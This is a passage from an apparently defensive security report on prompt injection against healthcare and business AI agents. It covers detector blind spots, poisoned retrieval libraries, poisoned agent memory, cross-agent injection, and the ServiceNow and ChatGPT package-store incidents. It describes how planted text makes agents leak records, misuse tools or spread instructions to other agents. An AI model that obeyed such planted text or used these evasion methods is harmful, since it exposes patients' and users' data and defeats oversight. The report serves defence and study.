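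The original design gave one agent access to every tool. It also assembled the model's input in the user's browser, from copies of records that the database's access rules no longer protected. All requests shared one conversation, so an injection in one user's request could retrieve another patient's report.

The redesign assembled the input on the server and divided the work among four agents. Each agent received only the data and tools for its own task, started fresh on every call, and could call only the tools on its list. A detector also screened each request, including the text fields of the visit record, before any model read it.

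Kearns wrote 20 attacks for each of three ways in and ran each attack once per model.

| Where the injected text was | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text fields of the visit record | 42% | 25% |
| Notes attached to X-rays in the library | 31% | 10% |
| The request from the user's browser, altered on its way to the server | 59% | Not applicable |

The redesign removed the last of these by no longer using input from the browser to build the prompt. That attack is closer to direct injection, since a logged-in user carries it out. The other two reductions are statistically significant, and attack success fell for all five models on both routes. No model resisted every attack in either design.

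The improvement was greatest for attacks that needed something outside the report-writing task. Kearns grouped these attacks by the attacker's goal and counted those through record fields and the X-ray library together.

| Attacker's goal | Successes, original design | Successes, redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 9 of 70 | 3 of 70 |
| Misuse a tool | 7 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
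| Replace the report with other text | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

Seven of the nine disclosures in the original design exposed patient records. The three in the redesign exposed no patient records, only things like the system prompt or the list of tools. Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded against the redesign, 32 changed the report's Covid-19 finding, which the report-writing agent can do without any extra access.

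The detector rejected only 2 of the 20 attacks in record fields, both of which used stock phrases. It flagged a third attack but let it through. It compared each text with 55 known injection phrases, looked for suspicious keywords and measured how unusual the text was. It missed disguised wording and instructions written like a doctor's notes, and it never screened the material retrieved from the X-ray library. It blocked none of the ordinary report requests.

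In 43 trials, an attack worked on the original design but not on the redesign. The detector can account for at most six of these, and the limits on tools account for another six. In the latter six, the model still tried to make the forbidden call and the software blocked it, so the models were no better at resisting the text. Kearns could not attribute the remaining 31 to any one control.

The redesign also raised the share of reports without errors from 72.5% to 86.5%, though the median report took between 5 and 72 seconds longer.

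The comparison started from an unusually exposed design, which makes the improvement look larger than it would from a more careful one. Kearns wrote both the attacks and the detector's phrases, and one person scored the results knowing which design had produced them. Nobody adapted the attacks to the finished defences. With 20 attacks per model in each cell, the figures for individual models are rough, since a measured 20% is compatible with a true rate from 8% to 42%. The larger models that a hospital might buy could also behave differently.

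### Whether the scanner reads what the model reads

Kearns's detector missed the injection in the X-ray library notes because it checked the request on arrival, before the notes were added to the model's input. A detector can only find injections in the text it receives, and with indirect injection the model can receive different text in several ways.

A malicious site could recognise a particular AI agent and show the injection only to that agent. Khodayari and colleagues note that their archive would miss such pages. A scanner that fetches its own copy would miss them too. Injections can also disappear over time. When the researchers revisited the pages in January 2026, about three months after the archive's snapshot, a third of the injections placed in page elements had gone, for example because a job advert had closed. An investigator who opens a page after an incident may therefore not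 find the injection.

The most reliable remedy is to scan the exact text the software is about to add to the context window, and to keep a copy. But that text has usually been converted by then, which removes some injections and disguises others.

About 70% of the injections in the survey were in parts of web pages that browsers never show. Roughly half of these were in headers, the technical information a server sends ahead of a page, and the rest were in comments, descriptive tags and data meant for search engines. The other 30% were in ordinary page elements, which a browser could display, but 92% of those still present in January were hidden by layout tricks such as tiny type, text in the colour of the background or text behind another element. Only 236 of the 15,387 injections were visible to a person looking at the page.

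Suppose the clinic's software converts web pages to plain text before the model reads them. If it keeps only the text of page elements, it discards the headers, comments and tags, which contain most of the survey's injections. But a simple converter ignores styling, so it keeps tiny and invisible text. The model then reads a hidden line as an ordinary sentence, with no sign that it was hidden from human readers.

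The compliance tests fit this explanation. Models followed the planted text in 3.9% of tests with plain text, 1.1% with the page's HTML code, and 0.2% with the server's full response. The rates for the two longer formats are low partly because 20% of the HTML tests and 26% of the full-response tests ended in an error, mainly from input that was too long for the model. For plain text, the rate among injections that reached the model is probably also higher than 3.9%, because converting a page to plain text removes injections in headers, so some of those tests may have contained no injection.

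A detector that works on the converted text receives the same words as the model, but without the evidence that some were hidden. The original page keeps that evidence, but a detector that works on it also has to process text that the model will never read, which can cause more false alarms. The clinic could use both, by comparing the converted text with what a browser displays and flagging anything that reaches the model but does not appear on the screen. Khodayari and colleagues suggest treating invisibility as a warning sign in itself.

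That would need testing on real mail, because harmless messages hide text too. Marketing emails often contain a hidden line that appears only in the inbox preview, and web pages contain hidden labels for screen readers. The clinic could also delete hidden text before the model reads it, but this would remove some of those labels. Neither measure helps against a message like EchoLeak's, which passed as ordinary business correspondence and did not depend on hidden text.

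Even when a detector receives the right text, most of its alerts will be false because so few items are malicious. It may also have only one chance to detect an email that the attacker has tested beforehand.

The clinic already knows that the email came from outside, so no detector has to infer it. Reddy and Gujral recommend labelling outside text in the model's input and instructing the model never to act on commands in it, though training only makes the model likely to follow that instruction. A firmer option is to keep outside text away from the assistant altogether. Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft's patches reportedly let organisations do this with external communications in some contexts. But a clinic that did this for all its mail would also keep out referral letters and outside laboratory results, which are among the messages staff most want summarised.

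## Poisoned document libraries and agent memory

Even if a clinic keeps outside mail away from its assistant, outside text can still reach the assistant through the document library it searches. A supplier's leaflet or a copied web page may sit there for months before a question matches it. For an attack by this route to work, the search engine must retrieve the planted text and the language model must then follow its instructions.

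### How a search chooses its passages

Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe the usual retrieval process. The software splits each document into passages, and a model called an encoder turns each passage into a list of numbers, its embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the software embeds it too, scores passages by their similarity to it, and keeps the few that score highest. Some systems use another model to re-order the best candidates. Only the passages that remain enter the context window.

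A common similarity score is the dot product, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses three. A nurse asks how long a patient must fast before a glucose test, and the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0.0). The clinic's software returns the three highest-scoring passages.

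| Passage | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine: fasting before blood tests | (0.7, 0.7, 0.1) | 0.98 |
| Genuine: taking blood samples | (0.3, 0.9, 0.3) | 0.78 |
| Genuine: diet in diabetes | (0.6, 0.4, 0.7) | 0.72 |
| Genuine: opening hours | (0.1, 0.2, 1.0) | 0.20 |
| Planted A: repeats the nurse's question | (0.8, 0.6, 0.0) | 1.00 |
| Planted B: tells the assistant to email charts to a stranger | (0.1, 0.3, 0.9) | 0.26 |
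| Planted C: gives a false fasting time | (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.96 |

For planted passage C, the sum is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.0 × 0.1 = 0.96.

Suppose the attacker adds only one of the planted passages. Passage A gets the highest score and enters the context window, but it contains nothing that could mislead the model. Passage B could do serious damage if the model read it, but it scores too low for the search to return it. Passage C ranks second and pushes out the advice on diet, so the model reads a false fasting time next to the genuine one.

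### The two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived the two conditions that passage C meets. Let Q be the question, D the library, Γ the set of planted texts and R the wrong answer the attacker wants. The attacker needs

LLM(Q; E(Q; D ∪ Γ)) = R,

where E is the set of passages that the search returns from the combined library. A planted text can affect the answer only if it is in E, so it must score high enough for the target question. Zou and colleagues call this the retrieval condition. The generation condition is that the text must lead the model to answer R, which they check by giving the model that text alone. Passing this check makes success likelier but does not guarantee it, because the genuine passages that arrive alongside can outweigh the planted one.

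The two conditions can conflict, as in passage A. Zou and colleagues resolved this by giving each planted text two parts, one that matches the question and one that supports the wrong answer.

They tested the attack on 100 questions from each of three question-answering collections, with libraries of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. For each question they planted five texts, with no other access to the library or the search system. The systems gave the attacker's answer to between 88% and 99% of questions, depending on the collection and which of eight language models wrote the answers.

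Texts that met only one condition rarely worked. In one collection, the search always returned texts that only repeated the question, but the model gave the wrong answer just 3% of the time. The search never returned texts that the researchers had optimised to control the model without matching the question, and the model gave the wrong answer 2% of the time.

A large library gave little protection, since five planted texts among millions were enough. The number of passages the search returned mattered more. When it returned more than five, genuine passages appeared alongside the planted ones and the attack succeeded less often.

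### What later tests changed

The models in those tests date from 2023 or earlier. Later researchers reduced the number of texts an attacker needs, but also found that attack success varies far more than it appeared to in the early tests.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes attacks that plant a single text per question and outperform earlier methods. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) limited the attacker to one passage of at most 100 words, about what a person could slip into a wiki page. It compared five such attacks on eight models from four vendors, and no attack was strongest on every model. The attacks also lost effectiveness at different rates from one group of models to another.

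*Confundo* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the high figures. Earlier attacks worked only when the planted documents were short enough to avoid being split into passages, which the software normally does before using them. If a split separates the text that matches the question from the text that misleads the model, neither passage may do both. But *Confundo* also warns that a company that tests itself with these weak attacks may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

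Attack success also depends on the model. *Architecture Matters* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences in which systems built on Claude resisted much better than others. In the medical tests described earlier, MPIB and Kearns's report generator, planted documents also succeeded much less often than the roughly 90% reported in *PoisonedRAG*. A clinic therefore can't assume that the 90% figure applies to its own system, or that a newer model has reduced it to zero.

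### Planted orders and planted facts

Passage B gives an order, which can make an agent use its tools, for example to send out charts. Passage C states a falsehood, which usually changes what the assistant says or decides. A falsehood can still cause legal or physical harm, for instance if a lending agent applies a policy the lender never adopted, or a nurse gives a patient the wrong preparation for a test.

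Zou and colleagues compared planted instructions with planted false facts, including the target question in the instructions so that the search could find them. In the three collections, the instructions produced the attacker's answer 62%, 93% and 71% of the time, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% for false facts, partly because the search returned the instructions less often. They also expected instructions to be easier to detect, and results from later detectors support this.

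### Which regulated stores an attacker could poison

Guideline and drug libraries usually contain no patient records, so adding a false passage to one may not be a breach of protected health information. But doctors and nurses act on answers drawn from these libraries, and an agent may copy those answers into charts. Similarly, the policy libraries that lenders search for credit and identity checks may hold no customer data, but one planted passage can affect many applicants.

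Indexed patient notes are a target for attackers and also a route for prompt injection, because they contain text from outsiders, such as referral letters and patients' own descriptions of their symptoms. If the search covers all patients, it can return a sentence planted in one patient's notes when a doctor asks about another patient with similar symptoms.

An index that drops the source system's access rules makes this worse. It can return notes that the person asking has no right to see, and it can give senior staff answers containing text from a part of the system that almost anyone may write to. Mu and colleagues list dynamic access control among the defences. For the clinic, this would mean storing each note's access rules with its passages and searching only the passages the current user may open.

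Attackers do not always need to break into a system to add text to its document library. Zou and colleagues mention insiders and anyone who edits a public page that the library copies. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) adds product reviews and support tickets. A clinic that indexes its answered patient messages so that staff can reuse good replies also lets patients add text to its library.

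### Memory that the agent writes itself

Many agents save notes at the end of a session and search them at the start of the next. This works like document retrieval, except that the agent writes the documents itself, so one compromised session can affect later ones.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely states that the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice. An agent that saves the "preference" may forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its context window.

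Yang and colleagues measured this on five open-source memory systems. They joined AgentDojo's tasks into 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions and planted one text in something the agent read in the first session. The agent then did ordinary tasks without further interference. The table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Luna for planted texts they had refined for each memory system.

| Memory system | Planted text stored | Worked in the session where it arrived | Later tasks where the search returned it | Later tasks where it worked | Sequences where it worked at least once later |
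|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 19% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 4% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 96% | 26% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 10% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 99% | 25% | 93% | 30% | 67% |

In every system, the planted text was more likely to work after the session where it arrived than during it. A security team that reviewed only the first session would have found nothing wrong in at least 74% of sequences.

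The systems differ because they store and search notes differently. Graphiti kept the planted text almost every time, but its search returns short statements of fact instead of full session records, so the planted text often did not appear in the results. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session, and that step sometimes left the planted text out, although neither this step nor Graphiti's search was designed as a defence.

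Planted texts that the researchers had not refined worked at least once later in 15% to 46% of sequences. The attack was also weaker when the agent's memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. The planted text then worked in between 0% (Letta) and 5% (Memora) of later tasks. Because each sequence included many tasks, Memora's 5% still meant that the attack worked at least once in 45% of sequences. A clinic's agent would also have a long history, so the figures for agents with existing conversations are probably the closest to its situation.

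### Checks when a document enters

The clinic can check each document once, when someone adds it to the library. Nobody is waiting for an answer at that point, so the clinic can use a slow detector or a human reviewer. A judge model that took ten seconds per passage would check 10,000 passages in about 28 hours.

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured how well simple cleaning works. They built a library of 6,200 pages in the style of social media, planted instructions in places such as hidden page elements and image descriptions, and tested three defences. Sanitisation removes hidden text from a page as it enters the library, and normalisation replaces disguised characters with ordinary ones. The third defence requires the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence of its answer and to rewrite any sentence that lacks a citation.

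Models followed the planted instructions for 24.9% of questions without defences. Sanitisation alone reduced this to 13.1%, normalisation alone to 21.3%, and all three defences together to 4.7%. On 2,350 pages collected from real blogs, documentation and forums, the three defences reduced the rate from 22.7% to 4.3%. When the researchers adapted the attacks, the rate was 28.9% without defences and 5.4% with them. Sanitisation added about 3% to the response time.

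About half of the attacks that still worked were plain commands in the visible text of a page, which sanitisation does not remove because it cannot distinguish them from legitimate content. The figures also cover only planted instructions. Requiring citations would not stop the model from giving the false fasting time, since it could cite the planted passage.

An entry check also can't take the user's question into account, because it runs before anyone has asked one. "Delete the previous entry" is normal in a software manual but suspicious in an answer about a patient's allergies. The clinic has to run the check again whenever someone edits a document, or an attacker could submit a harmless version and change it after approval.

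### Checks on what the search returns

A detector that runs after the search can compare each retrieved passage with the question. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) presents nokast-secureRAG, a language model small enough to run on local hardware. The model reads the question and the retrieved text together, writes a short explanation, and labels the pair safe, suspicious or malicious.

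Rai trained the detector on examples generated by a larger model, keeping only those that a second large model labelled the same way. On 659 new examples generated by the same process, it caught 99.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless pairs. The ProtectAI classifier, which read only the retrieved text, caught 88.8% and wrongly flagged 7.0%.

Rai also built 120 pairs in which the same sentence was harmless in one setting and an attack in another. The small model labelled both halves correctly for 75% of the pairs, ProtectAI's model for 54%, and a keyword filter for 17.5%. Telling the two apart would matter in medicine, where orders to stop or override something are routine. In the main test, though, the question contributed little, as the small model still caught 98.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless text without it.

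Rai also ran the detector on 300 of PoisonedRAG's passages, which state false facts but contain no instructions. It caught 0.7% of them, compared with 14.3% for the same model before training, so training it to recognise instructions apparently made it less likely to flag false statements. Rai recommends a separate fact check for organisations concerned about this kind of poisoning.

Rai has not tested the detector on medical, financial or legal documents, and notes that their dense, instruction-like text could shift the boundary between safe and malicious. Even if the 2.6% false-positive rate held, a clinic that checked five passages separately for each question would flag at least one harmless passage for about 12% of questions, assuming the errors were independent. A single check took 293 to 404 milliseconds.

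Ahmed and colleagues combined several checks that take less compute. Their framework screens the user's message, labels each part of the context window with its source, scans retrieved passages for known attack wording, and checks the answer before the user receives it. It reduced the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3% across GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. It wrongly blocked or altered 4.8% of harmless requests and added a median of 61 milliseconds of latency.

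On its own, the part of the framework that handles retrieved text (source labels plus a scanner) lowered the attack success rate only to 51.8%. Of the 32 attacks that got past the full framework, eight were planted passages that hinted at a change of behaviour without ordering one. The 4.8% does not show how often the scanner would reject a genuine guideline in a library, because the harmless test items were customers' questions.

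The headline result warrants caution for two reasons. The test system was a customer-support chatbot with 500 product documents. Ahmed and colleagues also list sources for 2,240 attacks, but their dataset contains 2,840, and they do not explain the difference.

### When the test poison gives itself away

Some filters look for false facts, and many have reported near-perfect detection scores. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) found that such scores often depend on how researchers made the poisoned passages. Test passages tend to share surface features, such as wording copied from the target question or an unusual length, and a filter can learn to rely on those.

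Kumar and Sahaym removed one such feature from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else. The search still returned 93% of the passages for their target questions. But RAGuard, a filter that checks passages for odd wording and unusual similarity to the question, went from missing 19% of them to 76%.

AUROC can hide this kind of failure. Kumar and Sahaym also built a detector, which kept an AUROC of 0.953 on medical poison after an edit that left the false claims intact. But at the threshold they had set beforehand, the share of poison it missed rose from zero to 98.6%. The detector still ranked most poison above most harmless text, but nearly all the scores had fallen below the threshold. Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false positives reduced the misses to 32%. A clinic could do that only if it noticed the problem, and it would have no labelled poison to test the detector with.

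Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations, 12 of which gave no false positive rate for the threshold in use. They measured these rates themselves on general, medical, financial and legal collections.

| Filter | What it looks for | Harmless passages flagged | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Text that a language model finds improbable | 0.3% | 503 ms |
| Duplicate check | Near-identical passages | 3.9% | 0.4 ms |
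| RAGDefender | Clusters and shared terms among the returned passages | 5.7% | 19 ms |
| RAGuard | Odd wording within a passage, unusual similarity to the question | 9.8% | 487 ms |
| DRS | Passages that differ from the library's normal pattern | 10.3% | 0.4 ms |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Tight clusters among the returned passages | 24.4% | 125 ms |
| Contradiction check | Returned passages that contradict each other | 42.0% | 7,258 ms |

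The low rate for perplexity is not a good reason to use that filter, because it missed all of PoisonedRAG's original passages, which a language model had written in fluent English. The contradiction check can flag legitimate passages that disagree, such as old and new editions of a guideline or rules for adults and for children.

Blocking a passage can also cause errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without a defence. Existing defences prevented some attacks, but in some other cases they introduced the attacker's answer where it had not appeared without the defence. An overall attack success rate does not show this, because the attacks that a defence stops offset the new failures it causes.

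### Checks across the whole collection

A clinic can also scan the whole library for planted text without waiting for a question. If an attacker plants five versions of the same false claim, their embeddings will be very similar and may stand out as an unusually tight cluster. Exact duplicates are easier to find, but Zou and colleagues found that removing them did not lower their attack's success rate, because a language model had worded each text differently.

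Genuine documents form clusters too, for example when a hospital issues the same discharge advice for several wards, and a single planted passage forms none. DRS should in principle be better at catching a single passage, because it learns what normal embeddings in the library look like and flags exceptions. Its designers' rule should have flagged 1% of harmless passages, but in Kumar and Sahaym's tests it flagged 10.3%. In a library of 10,000 passages, that would be about 1,000 to review. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) treats the subject of a collection as the main factor in how hard poisoned passages are to detect, so a threshold that works for a lender's policies may not work for a drug library.

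Another approach is to remove a passage and see whether the answer changes. The clinic could keep a list of questions where a wrong answer would be dangerous, and have its assistant answer each one once with all the retrieved passages and once with each passage left out in turn. If the fasting time changes only when passage C is missing, a pharmacist or nurse should read passage C. With five passages per question, this takes six answers, so 200 questions would need 1,200 answers per run, which is practical overnight but not while a patient waits.

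This test can miss an attack with several planted passages, since removing one leaves the others to support the false answer. It also flags a new guideline that correctly overturns old advice. A related defence, RobustRAG, splits the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group, and takes a vote. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested it and four other defences against single planted passages. All five reduced the attacks' success, but some attacks still worked against each defence in some settings.

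| When the check runs | What it has to work with | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| On entry | The original document, its author and plenty of time | Text that is harmful only in answer to a particular question |
| At retrieval | The question and the passages beside it | False facts in ordinary wording |
| Across the collection | Every passage and its neighbours | A single planted passage that resembles genuine ones |

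### Defending an agent's memory

It is harder to screen what enters an agent's memory than what enters a document library, because the agent writes to its memory constantly and in its own words. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), a filter gave each candidate entry a trust score and rejected all 23 that reached it, so neither poisoned nor useful entries got into memory.

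*MAFIA* (2026) tests A-MemGuard, a defence that checks memories when they are retrieved, on an agent that works with MIMIC-III, a research database of de-identified intensive-care records. A-MemGuard has a language model write out a line of reasoning from each retrieved memory, then flags any memory whose reasoning is unsafe or does not fit with the others. The test used 103 questions, with four memories retrieved for each.

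In three of the nine test settings, A-MemGuard flagged 59% to 76% of the poisoned memories that were retrieved, depending on the setting and the attack, but it also flagged 40% to 48% of the harmless ones. If all four retrieved memories were harmless, it would discard nearly two of them on average. *MAFIA* concludes that this false positive rate rules out using A-MemGuard on its own in those settings. A consistency check may do badly on patients' histories because they differ for good reasons.

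*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that looks at the order of an agent's operations and raises an alarm when the agent sends a message after recalling something from memory. Across 4,360 harmless sessions, the detector could not distinguish an agent that recalls a deadline and emails the team from one that is leaking data. The two differ only in the recipient's address, which the detector does not use.

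### Why staying in the library helps both sides

Poisoned text stored in a document library or agent memory takes longer to discover because the attacker adds it long before the damage appears. By the time a nurse receives the false fasting time, the person who added the passage may have closed their account, and the logs from that day may be gone. The nurse's question is harmless, and the answer cites a document in the clinic's own library. The lender that Guda and colleagues describe had the same difficulty with a policy that was out of date rather than poisoned.

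Planted text usually has to stay in place to keep working, so it leaves evidence. A clinic can search its own library, whereas a web page may change before an investigator visits it. Once staff find one planted passage, they can look for others with similar embeddings, or from the same author or upload. If the software records which passages it retrieved for each question, staff can also list the answers that the planted passage may have affected.

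Memory needs extra care because agents copy and rewrite what they store. Yang and colleagues traced planted text by comparing snapshots of the memory before and after the session in which it arrived. In the tests with refined planted texts, the search returned poison in some later A-MEM sessions, and in 63% of those the results included a copy or rewritten version made after the planted text's first session. Deleting the original entry would have left these versions in place. Yang and colleagues needed a language model to recognise the rewritten versions, since a search for the exact words would not find them.

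Routine processing can also destroy the evidence. A clinic that rebuilds its index every night may overwrite the planted passage and its entry date, and an agent that condenses old memories may merge the poisoned one into a summary. Before deleting a suspicious passage, the clinic should save a copy with its source, its entry date and the questions that retrieved it.

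## Injection passed from one agent to another

An agent that saves notes can reword planted text before a later session reads it. When several agents share a job, the same rewording happens within seconds, and the agent that reads the result may have quite different permissions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) calls it cross-agent injection when one compromised agent puts instructions into messages that other agents read.

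### The hand-over at the clinic

Suppose the clinic has divided permissions between two agents. The assistant reads the shared inbox and can send email, but its account can't open insurance or payment records. The billing agent can open those records, but it has no email tool and never reads outside mail.

1. An outsider emails the inbox, posing as an insurer with a query about several patients' claims.
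2. The assistant summarises the email and turns it into a task: an insurer needs these patients' claim histories and policy numbers.
3. The software passes the task to the billing agent.
4. The billing agent opens the records, because preparing claim information for the assistant is its job.
5. The billing agent returns the records to the assistant, which emails them to the address in the original message.

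Neither agent exceeded its permissions. The clinic may still have a reportable breach at step 4, even if the email in step 5 bounces.

The hand-over drops the record of where the text came from. The request arrived in the inbox with a stranger's address attached, but by step 3 nothing in the billing agent's context window mentions the stranger. Vendors' instruction rankings give no authority to messages from other agents, but the billing agent has to act on the assistant's messages to do its job. If the software puts the task where a user's message normally goes, the model will also tend to give it a user's authority.

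The limits on the assistant's account also no longer apply after the hand-over, because the billing agent looks up the records using its own account. Nobody checks whether the person who started the chain is allowed to see them.

The records most at risk are therefore those that no single agent could both read and send. Someone reviewing each agent's access separately would wrongly conclude that claim histories can't leave the clinic by email. The clinic has to check what each agent can reach through the others. A lender has the same problem if one agent opens credit reports and another writes to applicants.

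Injected text can travel between agents in several ways:

| Form | How the text travels |
|---|---|
| Relayed instruction | An agent reads the text and asks another agent to act on it, often in new words |
| Self-copying prompt | The text orders each agent to reproduce it in full for the next one |
| Data left in shared storage | One agent or account writes to a store that another reads |

### Agents that enlist other agents: the ServiceNow case

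ServiceNow sells software that organisations use to handle support tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist product adds AI agents that can find and call on each other. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that an attacker could exploit this feature to steal company data. Aaron Costello discovered the problem at AppOmni, which sells security for business software.

Costello set up two of the agents that come with the product. One reads and categorises support tickets, and the other can read, create and update records. He also created a user with few rights, who could file tickets but couldn't read other people's. As that user, he filed a ticket whose description asked for the contents of a ticket the user couldn't open.

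When an administrator asked the first agent to deal with the new ticket, the agent enlisted the second, which copied the protected contents into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read them. By default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of the person who starts the interaction, so they followed the attacker's instructions with an administrator's access. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a malicious user an administrator and, where outgoing mail was enabled, to email out the contents of records. All of these attacks worked with ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection turned on.

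Three defaults let the agents enlist each other. The available language models supported the feature, agents published to the same chat channel joined the same team, and publishing an agent made it discoverable to its team. Costello suggests that many customers don't realise their agents are set up this way.

ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as intended. According to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, the company said it would not change the product, but it updated its documentation to state the risks more clearly. Costello didn't consider the behaviour a bug in the AI either, and blamed "certain default configuration options". Because ServiceNow won't change the product, customers have to find and change those options themselves.

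He advises putting agents into separate teams, each with only what one task needs, and running any tool that changes records or sends mail in supervised mode, where a person approves each action. He says the attacks work only when tools run without supervision. Separate teams limit the damage, but an injection can still exploit anything the agents on one team are able to do. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for such attacks, so it benefits from the warning, but customers can make both changes without buying anything.

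### Prompts that copy themselves

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes an injection that spreads from agent to agent like a computer virus. The injected text makes each agent drop its task, gives different instructions to agents with different tools, and tells each agent to copy the whole text into its output. It also contains a shared section where agents add data as the text passes through them.

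Stealing data required at least three agents. One read an infected document, email or web page and passed the text on. Another had access to a database and added personal records to the notebook. A third wrote and ran code that sent the notebook to the attacker. In attacks meant to deceive the user, the last agent left out the copying step, so the user received a malicious link without the text that had produced it.

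Lee and Tiwari compared self-copying injections with a simpler injection that only asked the first agent to pass an order to the second. When each agent received only messages from the agents just before it, the simpler injection rarely got past two agents, and only self-copying injections spread further. Self-copying injections also succeeded about 20% less often this way than when every agent received the full message history. A clinic can therefore slow the spread by sending each agent only the messages it needs.

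They also simulated towns of agents that met in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. On average, it took about five rounds to infect all ten agents in the smallest town and about eleven to infect all 50 in the largest. The infection spread this way only when the model that rated the importance of memories gave the injected text a high score. Otherwise, agents stopped recalling the text and the infection died out.

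These experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are now old. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports more resistance in a newer case study, where a tester tried to get an agent to publish a fake system announcement containing an injection to other agents on a simulated social network. The agent refused more than 14 variations. The case study involved only one agent and one tester, and a request to broadcast strange text is easier for a model to recognise than a business query in an email.

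Agents can also spread an injection without obeying it. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments in which agents sometimes forwarded an article to a chat channel with the injected text still inside. The scoring didn't count this as compliance, so when a judge model flagged it, the flag was counted as a false alarm. Attack success rates measured on one agent can therefore miss injections that the agent passes on.

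### A shared store between strangers' accounts: the Check Point case

Agents that never exchange messages can still affect each other through a shared data store. The security company Check Point showed this with ChatGPT. Its researchers found the flaw in June 2026 and published it on 8 September, according to the Russian news report *Чужую почту в Gmail можно читать с помощью ChatGPT* (CNews, 2026).

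ChatGPT runs code in a container, an isolated environment that belongs to one user's session. Containers couldn't reach the internet directly, and those of different accounts couldn't contact each other, but they all installed software through the same internal package service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that a container could attach notes to items in that service, and that containers from any account could read them. Check Point's researchers called this a "shared clipboard".

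The attack also needed an instruction in the victim's session. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to get one there. The victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that already contained the instruction, or use a custom version of ChatGPT with the instruction in its configuration. After that, a single ordinary message from the victim made ChatGPT reply as usual while also fetching a hidden command from the package service, carrying it out and leaving the result there for the attacker. In the demonstration, ChatGPT read email from the victim's connected Gmail account and relayed it to another ChatGPT account.

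The planted instruction only had to direct the session to the store. A detector scanning it would have found no request for anyone's mail, because that request arrived later by a path that no chat filter covered. The stolen data also left without an outgoing email or web address that a filter could block. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) reports that the victim got one sign, a small label showing that ChatGPT had accessed Gmail, but only after ChatGPT had read the mail.

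OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the package service, and the channel no longer worked when Check Point finished its report. The records at risk depended on what each victim had connected. For a doctor who had linked a mailbox of referral letters, they would have included protected health information. OpenAI offers an "Always ask" setting that requires the user's approval before a connected app acts, which could have revealed the hidden task to the user before it reached the mailbox.

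### What a detector can find between agents

A scanner at the clinic's inbox checks only the first email in the chain. If that email passes, the assistant writes every later message. Summarising also removes much of what detectors look for, such as hidden formatting, disguised characters and stock attack phrases. This leaves a short request in the same style as the assistant's genuine tasks.

In *Blind Spots in the Guard*, Pai (2026) measured how much an injection's style affects its detection, using documents instead of messages between agents. For 45 tasks in finance, law and general question answering, Pai had one language model write injections in the vocabulary and tone of the document they would sit in. Another language model, given a few examples of ordinary injections, acted as the detector.

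| Detector model | Ordinary injections caught | Injections in the document's style caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.8% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 55.6% |

The Llama detector was highly confident in 118 of its 122 misses, so sending only its uncertain verdicts to a reviewer would have caught almost none of them. Adding one example of the disguised style from each field raised Gemini's detection of disguised text from about 55% to 90%, but Llama's only from 11% to 19%. Pai's attacker had to ask a model to imitate the document's style. An assistant that summarises an email does this routinely, so detection between agents could be just as poor, though Pai didn't test it.

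Pai tested whether an injection spreads when three agents debate a question and only the first has read the injected document. With Gemini, 28% of the other agents adopted the first agent's position, and with Llama none did.

Paul and Nandy (2026) tested messages between agents directly in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*. They built a system of six agents that analyses companies' financial filings. An orchestrator hands out the work and collects the results, and the other agents retrieve documents, run code, analyse data, check compliance and write the output. They prepared 50 attack texts for each of 14 kinds of attack, tried them on three models and reported the highest success rate. They then added four defences, separately and together.

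| Defence | Typed by the user | In documents or tool results | Passed between agents | Aimed at the orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in system prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with provenance records | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
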